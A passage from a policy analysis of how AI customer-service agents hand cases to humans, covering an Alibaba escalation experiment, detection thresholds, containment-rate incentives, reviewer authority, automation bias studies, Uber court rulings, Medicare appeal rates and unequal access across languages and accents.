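The researchers then took 11,069 chats that the agent had begun and grouped them by whether and how they reached a human. They used 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker to match each chat to a similar one that a human had handled from start to finish.

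| What happened | Chats | Time taken | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities (technical escalation) | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt (emotional escalation) | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.928 |
| The worker stepped in before the software did | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
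| The agent finished alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The paper's time figures come from logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when the changes are small. Converted exactly, three of the four times are about 21%, 50% and 10% longer, and the fourth is about 48% shorter.

Technical escalations went fairly well. The customer lost some time, but the human solved the problem about as often as if they had handled it from the start. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure.

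The researchers explain the difference mainly by timing. The software usually noticed a technical problem early in the chat, but it noticed frustration late, after the customer had repeatedly failed to get anywhere with the agent. Workers who took over at that point also seemed to try less hard. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and they looked for less information and offered fewer solutions. An AI model that graded the chats found about as much empathy in their replies. The researchers suggest that workers make less effort when they think a customer is already lost.

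This is plausible, but workers' pay may be part of the explanation. Alibaba paid them for each standard chat, whoever finished it, so an angry customer took more of a worker's time for the same money. The difference in effort is also modest, at one message fewer out of ten, which hardly suggests that workers were giving up.

Matching is a bigger problem, because Alibaba assigned workers to the agent at random but did not choose at random which customers would become frustrated. The matched customer may have had the same kind of problem at the same time of day and stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a human too, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from a late handover. The emotional comparison also rests on just 446 chats, because few customers left ratings.

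Ratings also fell by 0.858 points when the agent finished alone, even though customers were no more likely to make contact again. The researchers attributed this to the agent's style of communication. If customers disliked talking to it, that may also explain much of the 0.928-point drop after emotional escalations. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that late handovers left problems unsolved.

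The experiment did not randomize whether handovers came early or late, so it cannot show how much an earlier one would have helped. It also provides little evidence about requests for a person, because none of the four groups consists of customers who made one. But a customer usually knows she is getting frustrated before software can tell from her messages. A visible button would let her switch to a person at that point.

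Alibaba's agent dates from 2024, and today's agents can handle far more than 5.8% of chats. They would probably make fewer technical handovers and may detect frustration sooner. The paper also cites a randomized experiment (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) in which AI help in online chats worked poorly when the company had already failed the customer. Better agents might improve those results too, but the customers who still need a human will increasingly be those whose cases have already gone wrong.

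### How sensitive detection should be

Some people who need a human will never ask for one. A seller may not know that a fraud flag is holding back her payment, or may assume that asking is pointless. Detection has to find these cases, and it will sometimes miss one or send staff a case that doesn't need a human.

Suppose that 300 of the marketplace's 10,000 cases need a human. It can choose between two settings for its detection software:

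| Setting | Needed a human and got one | Missed | Sent to staff unnecessarily | Total sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with 5% false alarms | 270 | 30 | 485 | 755 |
| Catches 98%, with 15% false alarms | 294 | 6 | 1,455 | 1,749 |

As with fraud flags, most of the cases sent to staff are false alarms, because those rates apply to the 9,700 cases that do not need a human. The more sensitive setting finds 24 more people who need help and sends staff 994 more cases. At 12 minutes each, the extra cases take about 199 hours, or just over eight hours for each extra person found.

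Whether that is worth it depends on how much those people would have lost. If an employee spends 12 minutes on each case at $30 an hour, each handover costs the marketplace $6, so 994 cost about $6,000. Finding the 24 people prevents $72,000 of harm if they are sellers who would each have lost $3,000, but only $288 if they are buyers who would each have lost $12.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Let *p* be the probability that the case needs a human, *L* the loss to the person if nobody steps in, and *c* the cost of handing it over. The agent should hand over when

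$$pL > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

With *c* at $6, the agent should hand a suspension to a human if there is more than a 0.2% chance that it needs one. The threshold is about 0.7% for a $900 refund and 50% for a $12 refund, so using one sensitivity setting for every kind of case would be a mistake.

The formula assumes that the human would fix the problem and that the software's probabilities are accurate. The software can hardly distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance, so the marketplace might as well skip the estimate for suspensions and automatically offer every seller a human.

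The result also depends on whose loss the company counts. If the marketplace sets *L* at the $60 in fees it would lose, rather than the seller's $3,000, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 10%. The software would then keep many cases that it should pass to a human, even though it was working as the company intended.

If people can easily ask for a human, fewer cases depend on detection. If 80% of the 30 people the less sensitive setting missed pressed the button, six would remain, as many as under the more sensitive setting. Other people would press it too, but at least they would want a human. The marketplace should then use its most sensitive detection mainly for people who are unlikely to ask, such as those who don't know about a decision against them.

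Detection also has to continue throughout the conversation. Chen and colleagues sorted requests into simple and complicated ones so that their agent could check the complicated ones more carefully. They call this escalation, but no human was involved. More requests became complicated partway through than were complicated from the first message. The later complications arose when the customer changed her mind or her records revealed something unexpected. An agent that checks only the first message would miss many complicated requests.

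In the main retail test, every request the software flagged as complicated really was complicated. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but it does not show how many complicated requests the software missed. The test also used simulated customers, who may be clearer about what they want than real ones.

### How containment targets and supplier pricing reward delay

Rules limiting the agent may not last if the company pays people to get around them. Many customer service managers watch the containment rate, the share of cases that end without reaching a human. It is easy to measure and closely related to staff costs, but it counts customers who gave up as successes (Brinsa, 2026, *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*), along with customers whose problems the agent solved.

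Suppose the marketplace's agent has 1,000 chats in a day. It solves 700 problems, 250 people reach a human and 50 give up, so the containment rate is 75%. The marketplace then moves the button for reaching a person behind two more menus, and another 50 people give up. Containment rises to 80%, although the agent still solves only 700 problems.

Counting a case as resolved when the chat closes would overstate how many problems the agent solves. In the Alibaba experiment, 43% of all chats, including those that humans handled, led to another contact about the same problem within seven days.

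The agent's supplier may have similar incentives. Suppliers once charged mainly for each employee who used their software. That makes less sense when the software does the employees' work, so suppliers increasingly charge per conversation, action or resolved case. With a price per resolved case, the supplier gets nothing for failing, but whether this is the best arrangement for the customer depends on how the contract defines "resolved."

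If the marketplace pays $1 for each chat that ends without a human, the supplier earns $750 on the original 1,000 chats, including $50 for the people who gave up. When the button moves and 50 more people give up, the supplier earns another $50. The marketplace pays that $50 but saves $300 in staff time. Both companies gain, so neither has a financial reason to move the button back.

The other pricing methods also have problems. A price per action rewards a supplier whose agent does more than it needs to. A flat price per conversation gives the supplier no financial reward for keeping people from a human or for solving their problems.

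If the marketplace prefers to pay by result, it can write the contract so that delay earns nothing:

- A prompt handover earns the supplier as much as a resolved case.
- A chat that the user abandons earns nothing.
- The marketplace waits seven days before paying for a resolved case, and pays nothing if the user has come back about the same problem.
- The supplier pays a penalty whenever someone asks for a human and the agent does not pass on the request.

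A supplier could exploit the first term by handing over every difficult case and some easy ones. The marketplace would notice fairly soon, because its staff would complain and its queue would grow. People who had asked for help and given up would be much harder to notice, so it makes sense to accept some unnecessary handovers.

The marketplace should also drop the containment target for its own managers, because a manager whose bonus depends on containment could still move the button behind another menu, regardless of the supplier's contract.

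## Giving the human the power to change the outcome

A suspended seller may reach a person at the marketplace within three minutes and still stay suspended, because that person has to follow a script or has no power to lift the suspension. Adam Levitin raised this objection to New York City's proposed rule, according to the National Law Review, and Natalia Garcia's phone call from Meta shows that such a problem can happen.

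The objection is a good reason to write the employee's powers into the guarantee. It is a poor reason to drop the guarantee, since without one the seller would not get even the phone call. (The marketplace's figures in this section are illustrative, as before.)

### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer must be able to lift the suspension, release any money the agent has withheld and clear the fraud flag without permission from the team that runs the agent. The reviewer also needs a budget for compensation, because an apology doesn't make up for a week of lost sales. Article 4 of Spain's customer service act similarly requires the service to let customers obtain the refunds and compensation that the law gives them.

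The software then has to carry out the reviewer's decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the system continues anyway, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what the system does next. Her subject is AI that writes code, but the marketplace could easily treat human review as advisory too. A reviewer might reopen the seller's account on Tuesday, and the agent might find the same suspicious pattern that night and suspend her again. The marketplace should therefore bar the agent from acting again on evidence that a human has rejected.

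Giving employees this much power has risks. A fraudster could bribe or persuade a reviewer to pay compensation for sales that never happened. The marketplace could let one reviewer reopen any account but require a second signature for compensation above, say, $2,000. The second signature has to come within the same two-day deadline so that it doesn't delay the case.

Promising reviewers enough time is easier than protecting that time. If a manager under pressure asks for 12 reviews a day instead of the planned six, each case gets 30 minutes instead of an hour, and the reviewer will probably skip whatever takes longest. That is likely to be reading the seller's evidence, because the agent's evidence is already organized on the screen.

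Other measures to empower reviewers can fail if reviewers earn less for disagreeing with the agent. Suppose the marketplace pays $10 for each finished review. Upholding a suspension takes 20 minutes if the reviewer copies the agent's reasons, but reversing it takes an hour because he has to release payments, work out compensation and explain his decision to the fraud team. He therefore earns $30 an hour when he agrees with the agent and $10 an hour when he disagrees. Alibaba's flat pay per chat may have had a similar effect.

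Paying reviewers by the hour removes most of this problem. Requiring equally full written reasons for upholding and reversing a decision removes more of it, because agreeing is then no longer quicker. A bonus for reversals would be no better than a penalty, because it would pay reviewers to let fraudsters back in.

### Handing over the case

The hand-over begins when the seller asks for a review. The software saves a copy of her file at that moment, so that nobody can tidy it later. The file should contain:

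- what the agent decided, when, under which rule and with which version of the software
- the orders, messages and login records it relied on, in their original form
- the reasons it recorded at the time
- the seller's account of events in her own words, with any documents she adds
- anything the agent has already told or promised her
- what the suspension costs her each day, and when the review is due

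The reasons need to be recorded when the decision is made. An AI agent can produce a fluent explanation at any time, but one written afterwards may have little to do with what led to the suspension. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary also sees only what the agent treated as relevant. If it mistook a holiday rush for fraud, its summary may list 300 sudden orders and omit the seller's three previous Decembers, which looked the same.

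Next, the seller sees a short version of the file and can correct it, which saves her from telling her story again. She reads that the agent suspended her for "unusual order volume," adds that she sells Christmas ornaments, and the reviewer has both statements before he starts. Spain's act helps but requires less. According to BOE, companies must give each complaint an identifying code that lets the customer follow its progress, and must make sure information passes from customer service to their other departments. They must also supply a receipt showing the content, date and time of the complaint, but generally only if the customer asks for one.

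One named reviewer is then responsible for the case until it closes. He asks for any missing documents, makes the decision and writes to the seller. If he falls ill, his manager gives the case to someone else and tells the seller who it is. If no one is responsible for a case, it can move between the fraud, payments and support teams for weeks while each team meets its own targets.

The seller may also want to speak to someone more senior than the first employee she reaches. Article 8.3 of the Spanish act gives dissatisfied customers access to a supervisor or a quality department. But it doesn't require that the supervisor have any more power than the employee, so a company could comply by offering a more senior person who follows the same script. If the seller asks for a supervisor, the marketplace should connect her to someone who can lift the suspension.

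### What happens to the decision in the meantime

A two-day review is much less useful if the seller loses two days of income while she waits. Article 4.4 of the Spanish act generally bars companies from suspending continuing services, such as electricity, until they have answered a related complaint. The protection continues if the customer takes the dispute to an outside body, and in most sectors Article 13 then also stops the company from pursuing the debt. Exceptions apply where keeping the service running could endanger people or property, or where the sector has different rules.

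However, Article 4.4 helps only a customer who complains before the company cuts her off. That works for an unpaid electricity bill, since the supplier usually sends warnings first. But the marketplace's agent can suspend an account in less than a second, and the seller learns of the problem only after her listings are gone. A rule that copied Spain's wording would protect almost nobody on the marketplace unless it also required advance notice.

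If notice would give a fraudster time to empty the account, the marketplace could suspend the seller without notice, then let her sell again but hold her earnings once she asks for a review. Suppose she sells $400 of goods a day, and the two-working-day review takes four days because of a weekend. Under a full suspension, she loses $1,600 in sales. If the marketplace only holds her earnings, she gets the money four days late, and if she turns out to be a fraudster, the marketplace can use it to refund her buyers. Some cases still need a full suspension, such as a seller whose medicines appear to be counterfeit, because a refund would not repair the harm.

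### Automation bias

A reviewer with a full file, an hour and a budget may still agree with the agent simply because its answer is worded confidently. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is good evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with suggestions from ChatGPT that they could consult or ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training alone evidently doesn't solve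 the problem.

Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was right to about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

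An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is closer to the marketplace's work. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. A human who checks decisions one at a time will struggle to notice a bias that shows up only across hundreds.

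None of these studies tested appeals. A reviewer of appeals has an advantage over a doctor with a suggestion on the screen, because someone has told him that the machine is wrong and why. That should make him more alert, although no one knows by how much. But if most of the sellers who appeal are fraudsters, he will get used to agreeing with the agent, and better agents will strengthen the habit.

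The order in which the reviewer sees the evidence and the agent's reasons probably matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in invented criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. The marketplace can apply this cheaply by showing the reviewer the original records and the seller's statement first, asking for a provisional decision, and only then revealing the agent's reasons. It can also slip in a few old cases that the agent is known to have got wrong, to test whether reviewers catch the errors.

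### Whether human review makes bad systems respectable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view, requiring oversight then makes matters worse, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human overseeing it, and can blame that human when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval before it starts using the algorithm.

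The marketplace could misuse its guarantee in this way. It might let the agent suspend sellers on flimsy evidence and reply to complaints that every seller can have a human review. Sellers who never ask for a review would stay suspended, even if they had done nothing wrong.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several things a human can do besides catching errors, such as giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity and slowing a process down. They fault lawmakers for adding a human without deciding what the human should do and equipping them to do it. This answers part of Green's criticism, but a seller who is refused still has no income, even if a human treated them with dignity.

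A better reply here is that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who monitor an algorithm's output as it comes, while an appeal brings in information the algorithm never had. The seller of Christmas ornaments can explain her orders, and the explanation is so simple that even a tired reviewer with a mild bias toward the agent could get her case right. Green's proposal is also compatible with the guarantee, because the marketplace can test the agent before letting it suspend anyone and still offer reviews afterwards.

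Green's argument is stronger for decisions that affect everyone a little. The Dutch foundation WIE International has brought a collective action against Uber. Its summary of the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, accuses the company of using software to set drivers' pay and allocate rides without human intervention. The foundation's economists provisionally estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch data set came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Uber may defeat these allegations. But if they are right, somebody would have to change the formula, because a reviewer could not fix the problem by correcting one fare at a time.

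### How courts tell real review from nominal review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's rulings of April 4, 2023 remain the most instructive on what counts as human review. Turner (2023) describes three linked judgments in favor of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs over opaque software that helped manage, fine and dismiss them. The drivers wanted to know how the software worked, and their right to an explanation depended on whether it had made the decisions alone.

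Uber told the court that its Risk team in Krakow investigated every signal of possible fraud by hand. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that internal protocols required the team to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming fraud. A lower court had accepted that people made the decisions, but the appeal court saw no proof that their role was much more than symbolic.

The court found little evidence of real review, and Uber's written protocols did not make up for that. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and decided their cases based on those conversations. TaxiPoint quotes a further criticism that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

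In the deactivation case, the court held that software alone had dismissed three of the four drivers, but the fourth driver's claim failed. The ruling therefore depended on what Uber could prove about each dismissal, and it doesn't establish that a remote team working from a fraud signal can never carry out a proper review.

Data protection authorities apply much the same test. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that under the European guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in 2018, the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a symbolic gesture is not enough. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office likewise expects reviewers to weigh the software's recommendation against all the available data and not apply it routinely.

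A reviewer must meet both parts of the European test. A skilled employee who cannot reopen an account would fail it, and so would a senior manager who approves suspensions without understanding the fraud model.

The rulings also have a consequence that Metikoš criticizes. The court read the right to an explanation as covering only decisions that software makes alone. A company that adds a genuine reviewer could therefore owe the driver less explanation than one that adds nobody, even if the software still largely determined the decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. The marketplace avoids the question by guaranteeing written reasons whether a person or software decides.

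Giving a full account of the fraud model in those reasons would teach criminals to evade it. Uber and Ola made a similar argument about trade secrets. The court ruled that secrecy could not justify withholding everything, and required them to disclose which factors had counted and roughly how much, in enough detail for a driver to understand the decision. That standard seems reasonable for the seller too. She could be told that the reason was "unusual order volume, mainly in the week of December 1", which is enough for her to know what to explain without revealing the threshold.

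### What Medicare appeals show

The best figures on what happens when people contest refusals come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide public health coverage, mostly to people over 65. They often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient.

KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed roughly 470,000 of the refusals (11.5%) and left more than 3.6 million unchallenged. About 380,000 of the appeals (80.7%) succeeded at least partly.

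KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a lower overturn rate for 2025, 67%, which is still most of the refusals that people appealed. The new figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, while the older one comes from reports by all insurers, so the drop doesn't mean that appeals became less successful. Rates also varied widely between insurers, with Centene overturning more than 90% of appealed refusals in 2025 and Kaiser Permanente 40%.

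For some kinds of care, nearly every appeal succeeds. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of the appeals. For every 10,000 requests, insurers refused 1,200. Patients won about 205 of those on appeal and never appealed 984.

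UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its contested refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An insurer that reverses almost every contested refusal saves money mainly on the people who don't contest theirs. The figures can't show that any insurer planned this, but insurers have an incentive to do it, and the marketplace would too.

These Medicare figures do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, so they are evidence about appeals in general. KFF notes that a bill in Congress would make insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of technology such as AI. The figures suggest that most people accept a refusal even when an appeal would probably succeed, and there is little reason to expect suspended sellers or disappointed buyers to be much more persistent.

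### Reading an overturn rate

People who appeal tend to have stronger cases, more at stake or a doctor willing to do the paperwork, so their success rate does not show that four out of five of all refusals in 2024 were wrong.

A random sample gives a very different number. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimated that 13% of refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The inspector general sampled 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them.

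If 13% of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 were also wrong, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests. They overturned only 380,000 on appeal, so at least 150,000 wrong refusals would have stood, even if every refusal they overturned was wrong. This estimate is rough because the share may well have changed in five years.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. But HHS OIG's 2022 audit also found cases in which insurers said the paperwork was insufficient when the records already in the file were enough. Most of the wrongly refused payments in the same audit came from human error in manual processing, so a human reviewer isn't necessarily more reliable than an automated system.

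An outside check after the insurer's review may also affect the overturn rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent body. Plans under Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic medical review. In 2025, the overturn rate was 47% for Medicaid plans and 43% for marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may look harder at an appeal when they know an outsider will check it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the patients and services also differ between the programs.

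Low reversal rates are just as ambiguous. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers reversed 36% of contested refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The rehabilitation rates ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. The insurer at 14% might make excellent first decisions, or its reviewers might uphold refusals by default.

The marketplace's numbers show how the same rate can describe opposite situations. Suppose the agent suspends 1,000 sellers and is wrong about 50 of them:

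| Situation | Sellers who appeal | Wrongly suspended sellers among them | Suspensions reversed | Overturn rate | Wrongly suspended sellers who get their accounts back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing is hard, reviewers are careful | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30 of 50 |
| Appealing is easy, reviewers are careful | 480 | 48 | 48 | 10% | 48 of 50 |
| Appealing is hard, reviewers mostly agree with the agent | 60 | 30 | 6 | 10% | 6 of 50 |

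If the marketplace made appeals easier, its overturn rate would fall from 50% to 10%, but it would help 18 more sellers. A journalist who saw only the rate might report that reviewers had stopped doing their job. That report would be correct in the third situation, which would produce the same rate.

An overturn rate therefore means little without the number of decisions and the number of appeals. KFF makes a similar complaint about the insurers' reports, which must give percentages but not counts. An insurer that overturned 0% of refusals may have rejected every appeal or received none. Someone independent also has to recheck a sample of the suspensions that reviewers upheld, to tell careful reviewers from compliant ones.

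An extreme reversal rate is still a reason to act if it is based on more than a handful of cases. If reviewers reverse 95% of one kind of suspension, the marketplace shouldn't wait for the remaining sellers to appeal, because most of them probably never will. It should take that decision away from the agent until the marketplace knows what is going wrong, and reopen the files of the sellers who didn't appeal.

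## Keeping human access free and equal

Even a reviewer with full authority can't help a suspended seller who can't afford to reach him, or who doesn't speak the language of the phone menu. A company can keep its promise to most people while failing the same small group every time, and it may not notice. (The marketplace's figures in this section are illustrative, as before.)

### Open and hidden prices

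Some companies charge openly for human contact, through a premium-rate phone line or a subscription that includes support. Stan McDowall paid Meta $72 for such a subscription.

Long waits can also cost people money. A courier who earns $20 an hour loses $20 of work by spending an hour on hold, and a cashier who can't use her phone during a shift may be unable to wait at all. Long waits probably discourage people with trivial problems, as a company could argue, but they also discourage people with serious problems and little free time. The people who couldn't get through to Missouri's call centers, for example, were applying for help to buy food.

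Some people can't use certain channels at all. Someone without a smartphone can't use an app, a deaf person may be unable to use an ordinary phone line, and Natalia Garcia couldn't log in to appeal.

### What Spain requires

Article 4.1 of Spain's customer service act requires companies' service to be free, universally accessible and non-discriminatory. Callers may still have to pay their phone company, but under Article 10 the call can't cost more than one to a standard landline or mobile number. A company that also runs a special-rate line must give an ordinary number equal prominence. It can't divert callers from a free number to a paid one or "directly or indirectly" earn extra revenue from customer service at customers' expense.

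Article 10.6 gives disabled people and those aged 65 or over priority by phone. Older people often find apps and websites harder to use, but the rule is crude because it ranks callers by age or disability rather than by how much they could lose. A 70-year-old with a late parcel would go ahead of a 40-year-old whose $900 refund the AI agent refused. The younger caller loses little, though, if the company has enough staff to answer everyone quickly.

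Article 15 requires companies to design their customer service so that everyone can use it, or to provide another route where that is technically impossible. Deaf callers can choose between written messages and an alternative such as video sign-language interpretation. The article also requires companies to presume that a customer is vulnerable if she says she is, which should spare her from sending medical records. It is less clear whether this presumption gives her priority by phone. If it does, a few people will lie to skip the queue, but demanding proof from everyone would probably do more harm.

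Spain also protects its regional languages. In Catalonia, for example, a customer can complain in Catalan or Spanish and must get an answer in the same language. The act gives no similar right to an immigrant who speaks only Arabic.

The act also amended the separate rules for banks. According to Clifford Chance's *Legal bites on consumer protection in Spain (I)* (2026), banks must offer personal assistance suited to a customer's age, nationality, disability and computer skills, but customers can't make formal complaints by phone. Someone who can't use a computer may therefore have to write a letter or visit a branch, and many Spanish towns have no branch, according to the act's preamble.

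California's act has no rule on fees or on equal treatment of different groups. The final text, as reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, generally lets a company that offers only online chat keep doing so, even though some customers can't type. The April version would have let customers choose between text, email and phone, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026).

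### Selling faster human support

A company covered by the Spanish act probably can't sell consumers faster access to a human, because the fee would be revenue from customer service, which the act prohibits. Selling that access as part of a bundle of benefits also looks hard to defend, because the act rules out indirect revenue too.

Elsewhere, there is a reasonable case for paid support. BSA, a software industry group, points out that business customers' support arrangements reflect how severe and complex their problems are. A company that loses thousands of dollars an hour when its software fails will pay for a quick answer, and its fees can fund more support staff. If a provider gives everyone the fastest service instead, customers who never call will help pay for it through higher prices.

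However, the company can sell more subscriptions if its free service is worse. Serving paying customers first also does not add capacity by itself, so other people wait longer.

Suppose the marketplace has 14 staff and gets 60 requests an hour, with an average wait of 2.9 minutes. If it sells priority to the people who make 40 of those requests, their average wait falls to about one minute, while everyone else's rises to 6.7 minutes. Adding a fifteenth employee cuts the wait for non-paying users to 2.7 minutes, slightly less than the original 2.9. At $30 an hour, that employee costs 75 cents per paid request, which a subscription could easily cover.

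The marketplace could therefore sell faster support fairly if it guaranteed everyone else a minimum level of service and hired enough people to provide it. It would have to publish that minimum before launching the subscription and check that it was met using only requests from people who don't pay, because an average that included subscribers could improve while everyone else waited longer.

Payment should also affect the order only among equally serious cases. A suspended seller with a free account should go ahead of a subscriber with a late parcel. The marketplace shouldn't sell faster reviews of its own decisions at all, because it would then earn more if its agent wrongly suspended more people.

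### Callers who speak another language

Even a free service can be much slower in one language than in another. UnidosUS (2023), a Latino civil rights organization, made 20 test calls in English and 20 in Spanish to Florida's Medicaid line, at various times on every day of the week. On average, English-speaking callers waited 36 minutes to reach a person, while Spanish-speaking callers waited two hours and 22 minutes.

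A larger test of 348 calls followed between September 2024 and February 2025. UnidosUS's *One year later* reports that 45% of the Spanish calls were disconnected before reaching a person, nine times the rate for English calls. The average wait was 54 minutes in Spanish and 13 in English (UnidosUS, 2025), but those averages cover only the calls that got through. One Spanish-speaking caller waited two hours and 14 minutes before the line went dead. If each attempt has a 45% chance of failing, a caller needs an average of 1.8 attempts to reach a person.

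In Chen, Banerjee and colleagues' *Access to New Clinic Appointments for Patients With Cancer* (2024), researchers posing as patients made 985 calls to cancer clinics in 12 states. They got an appointment or instructions for making one in 61% of English calls, 36% of Spanish calls and 19% of Mandarin calls. Of the 586 calls in Spanish or Mandarin, 110 ended because an automated menu asked for a response without giving instructions in the caller's language. Staff ended another 151 by saying "no" or hanging up when callers asked whether anyone spoke their language.

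Successful calls also took longer in other languages, averaging 6 minutes in English, 9.5 in Spanish and almost 18 in Mandarin. Judging staff by how many calls they finish would penalize those who help people through an interpreter. The marketplace should instead judge staff by the quality of their work and allow for the longer calls when deciding how many people to hire.

These studies measured ordinary call centers, and AI could well narrow the gap. An AI agent that speaks dozens of languages can take a request that no employee on duty would understand, and translation software can help the employee reply. A mistranslated sentence could decide a suspension case, so the seller should be able to ask for a human interpreter.

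### Triage that misjudges people

The marketplace may want to answer its biggest sellers first because they bring in the most fees. That rule isn't based on disability or income, but it would put a disabled woman who sells part-time behind a large shop, even if her sales are her only income and the shop has three other outlets. Triage for guaranteed cases should rank people by what they could lose, regardless of their value to the company.

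Voice software can do the same kind of harm if it understands some accents better than others. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested three companies' voice agents on 114 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges, with simulated callers. An agent passed a task only if it left the correct records in the database. Changing the callers' accents had very different effects:

| Voice agent | Tasks completed with American accents | Tasks completed with varied accents |
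|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% |
| xAI | 48% | 30% |
| Google | 45% | 44% |

Identity checks were the most common obstacle in the failures the researchers examined. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and could then do nothing further. On the marketplace, a caller whose accent the agent misheard could fail the check repeatedly, which is another reason to let her reach a person without passing it.

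The voices were synthetic, so the researchers call the accent results indicative. The agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do much better. But xAI's agent dropped 18 points and Google's dropped one, which suggests that the marketplace should test whichever product it buys.

In the same study, a text-based model completed 81% of the retail tasks, while the voice agents completed only 30% to 45% when the calls included noise, interruptions and varied accents. People who depend on the phone, including those who can't type, may therefore need a human more often.

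Dialect can cause trouble in writing too. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with 720 prompts based on questions Amazon had published, reworded in several kinds of English. Rufus got product questions wrong 6% of the time when they included the verb "to be," as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", but 69% of the time when the verb was left out, as it often is in African American and Singaporean English. In the latter case, Rufus usually went wrong by searching for other jackets.

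Software reworded those questions, so the audit shows how Rufus responded to certain grammar rather than how it responded to real speakers. Amazon may have fixed the problem since then. But an agent that misreads a question about a jacket could also misread a request to talk to a person. A button for reaching a person avoids that risk for anyone who can see and press it.

Frustration detectors can also misread dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. African American speakers of African American English judged the tweets that used the dialect most heavily. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger 25% of the time in tweets in general American English and 60% of the time in those in African American English.

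Misreading a speaker as angry could help her if it gets her to a human sooner, but it harms her if the software treats anger as abuse and blocks her. The label may also influence the employee who takes over, since Alibaba's workers seemed to make less effort with customers the software had marked as frustrated. Tweets from 2010 to 2014 are a poor substitute for support chats, and only three people judged the heavily dialectal ones, so the exact rates may not carry over. The marketplace could avoid much of the danger by using detected anger only to offer a human and by hiding the label from staff.

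### Checking each group separately

A good overall result can hide a serious failure. Suppose the marketplace receives 1,000 requests in a month and aims to answer 95% of them within three minutes:

| Language of request | Requests | Answered in time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Another language | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

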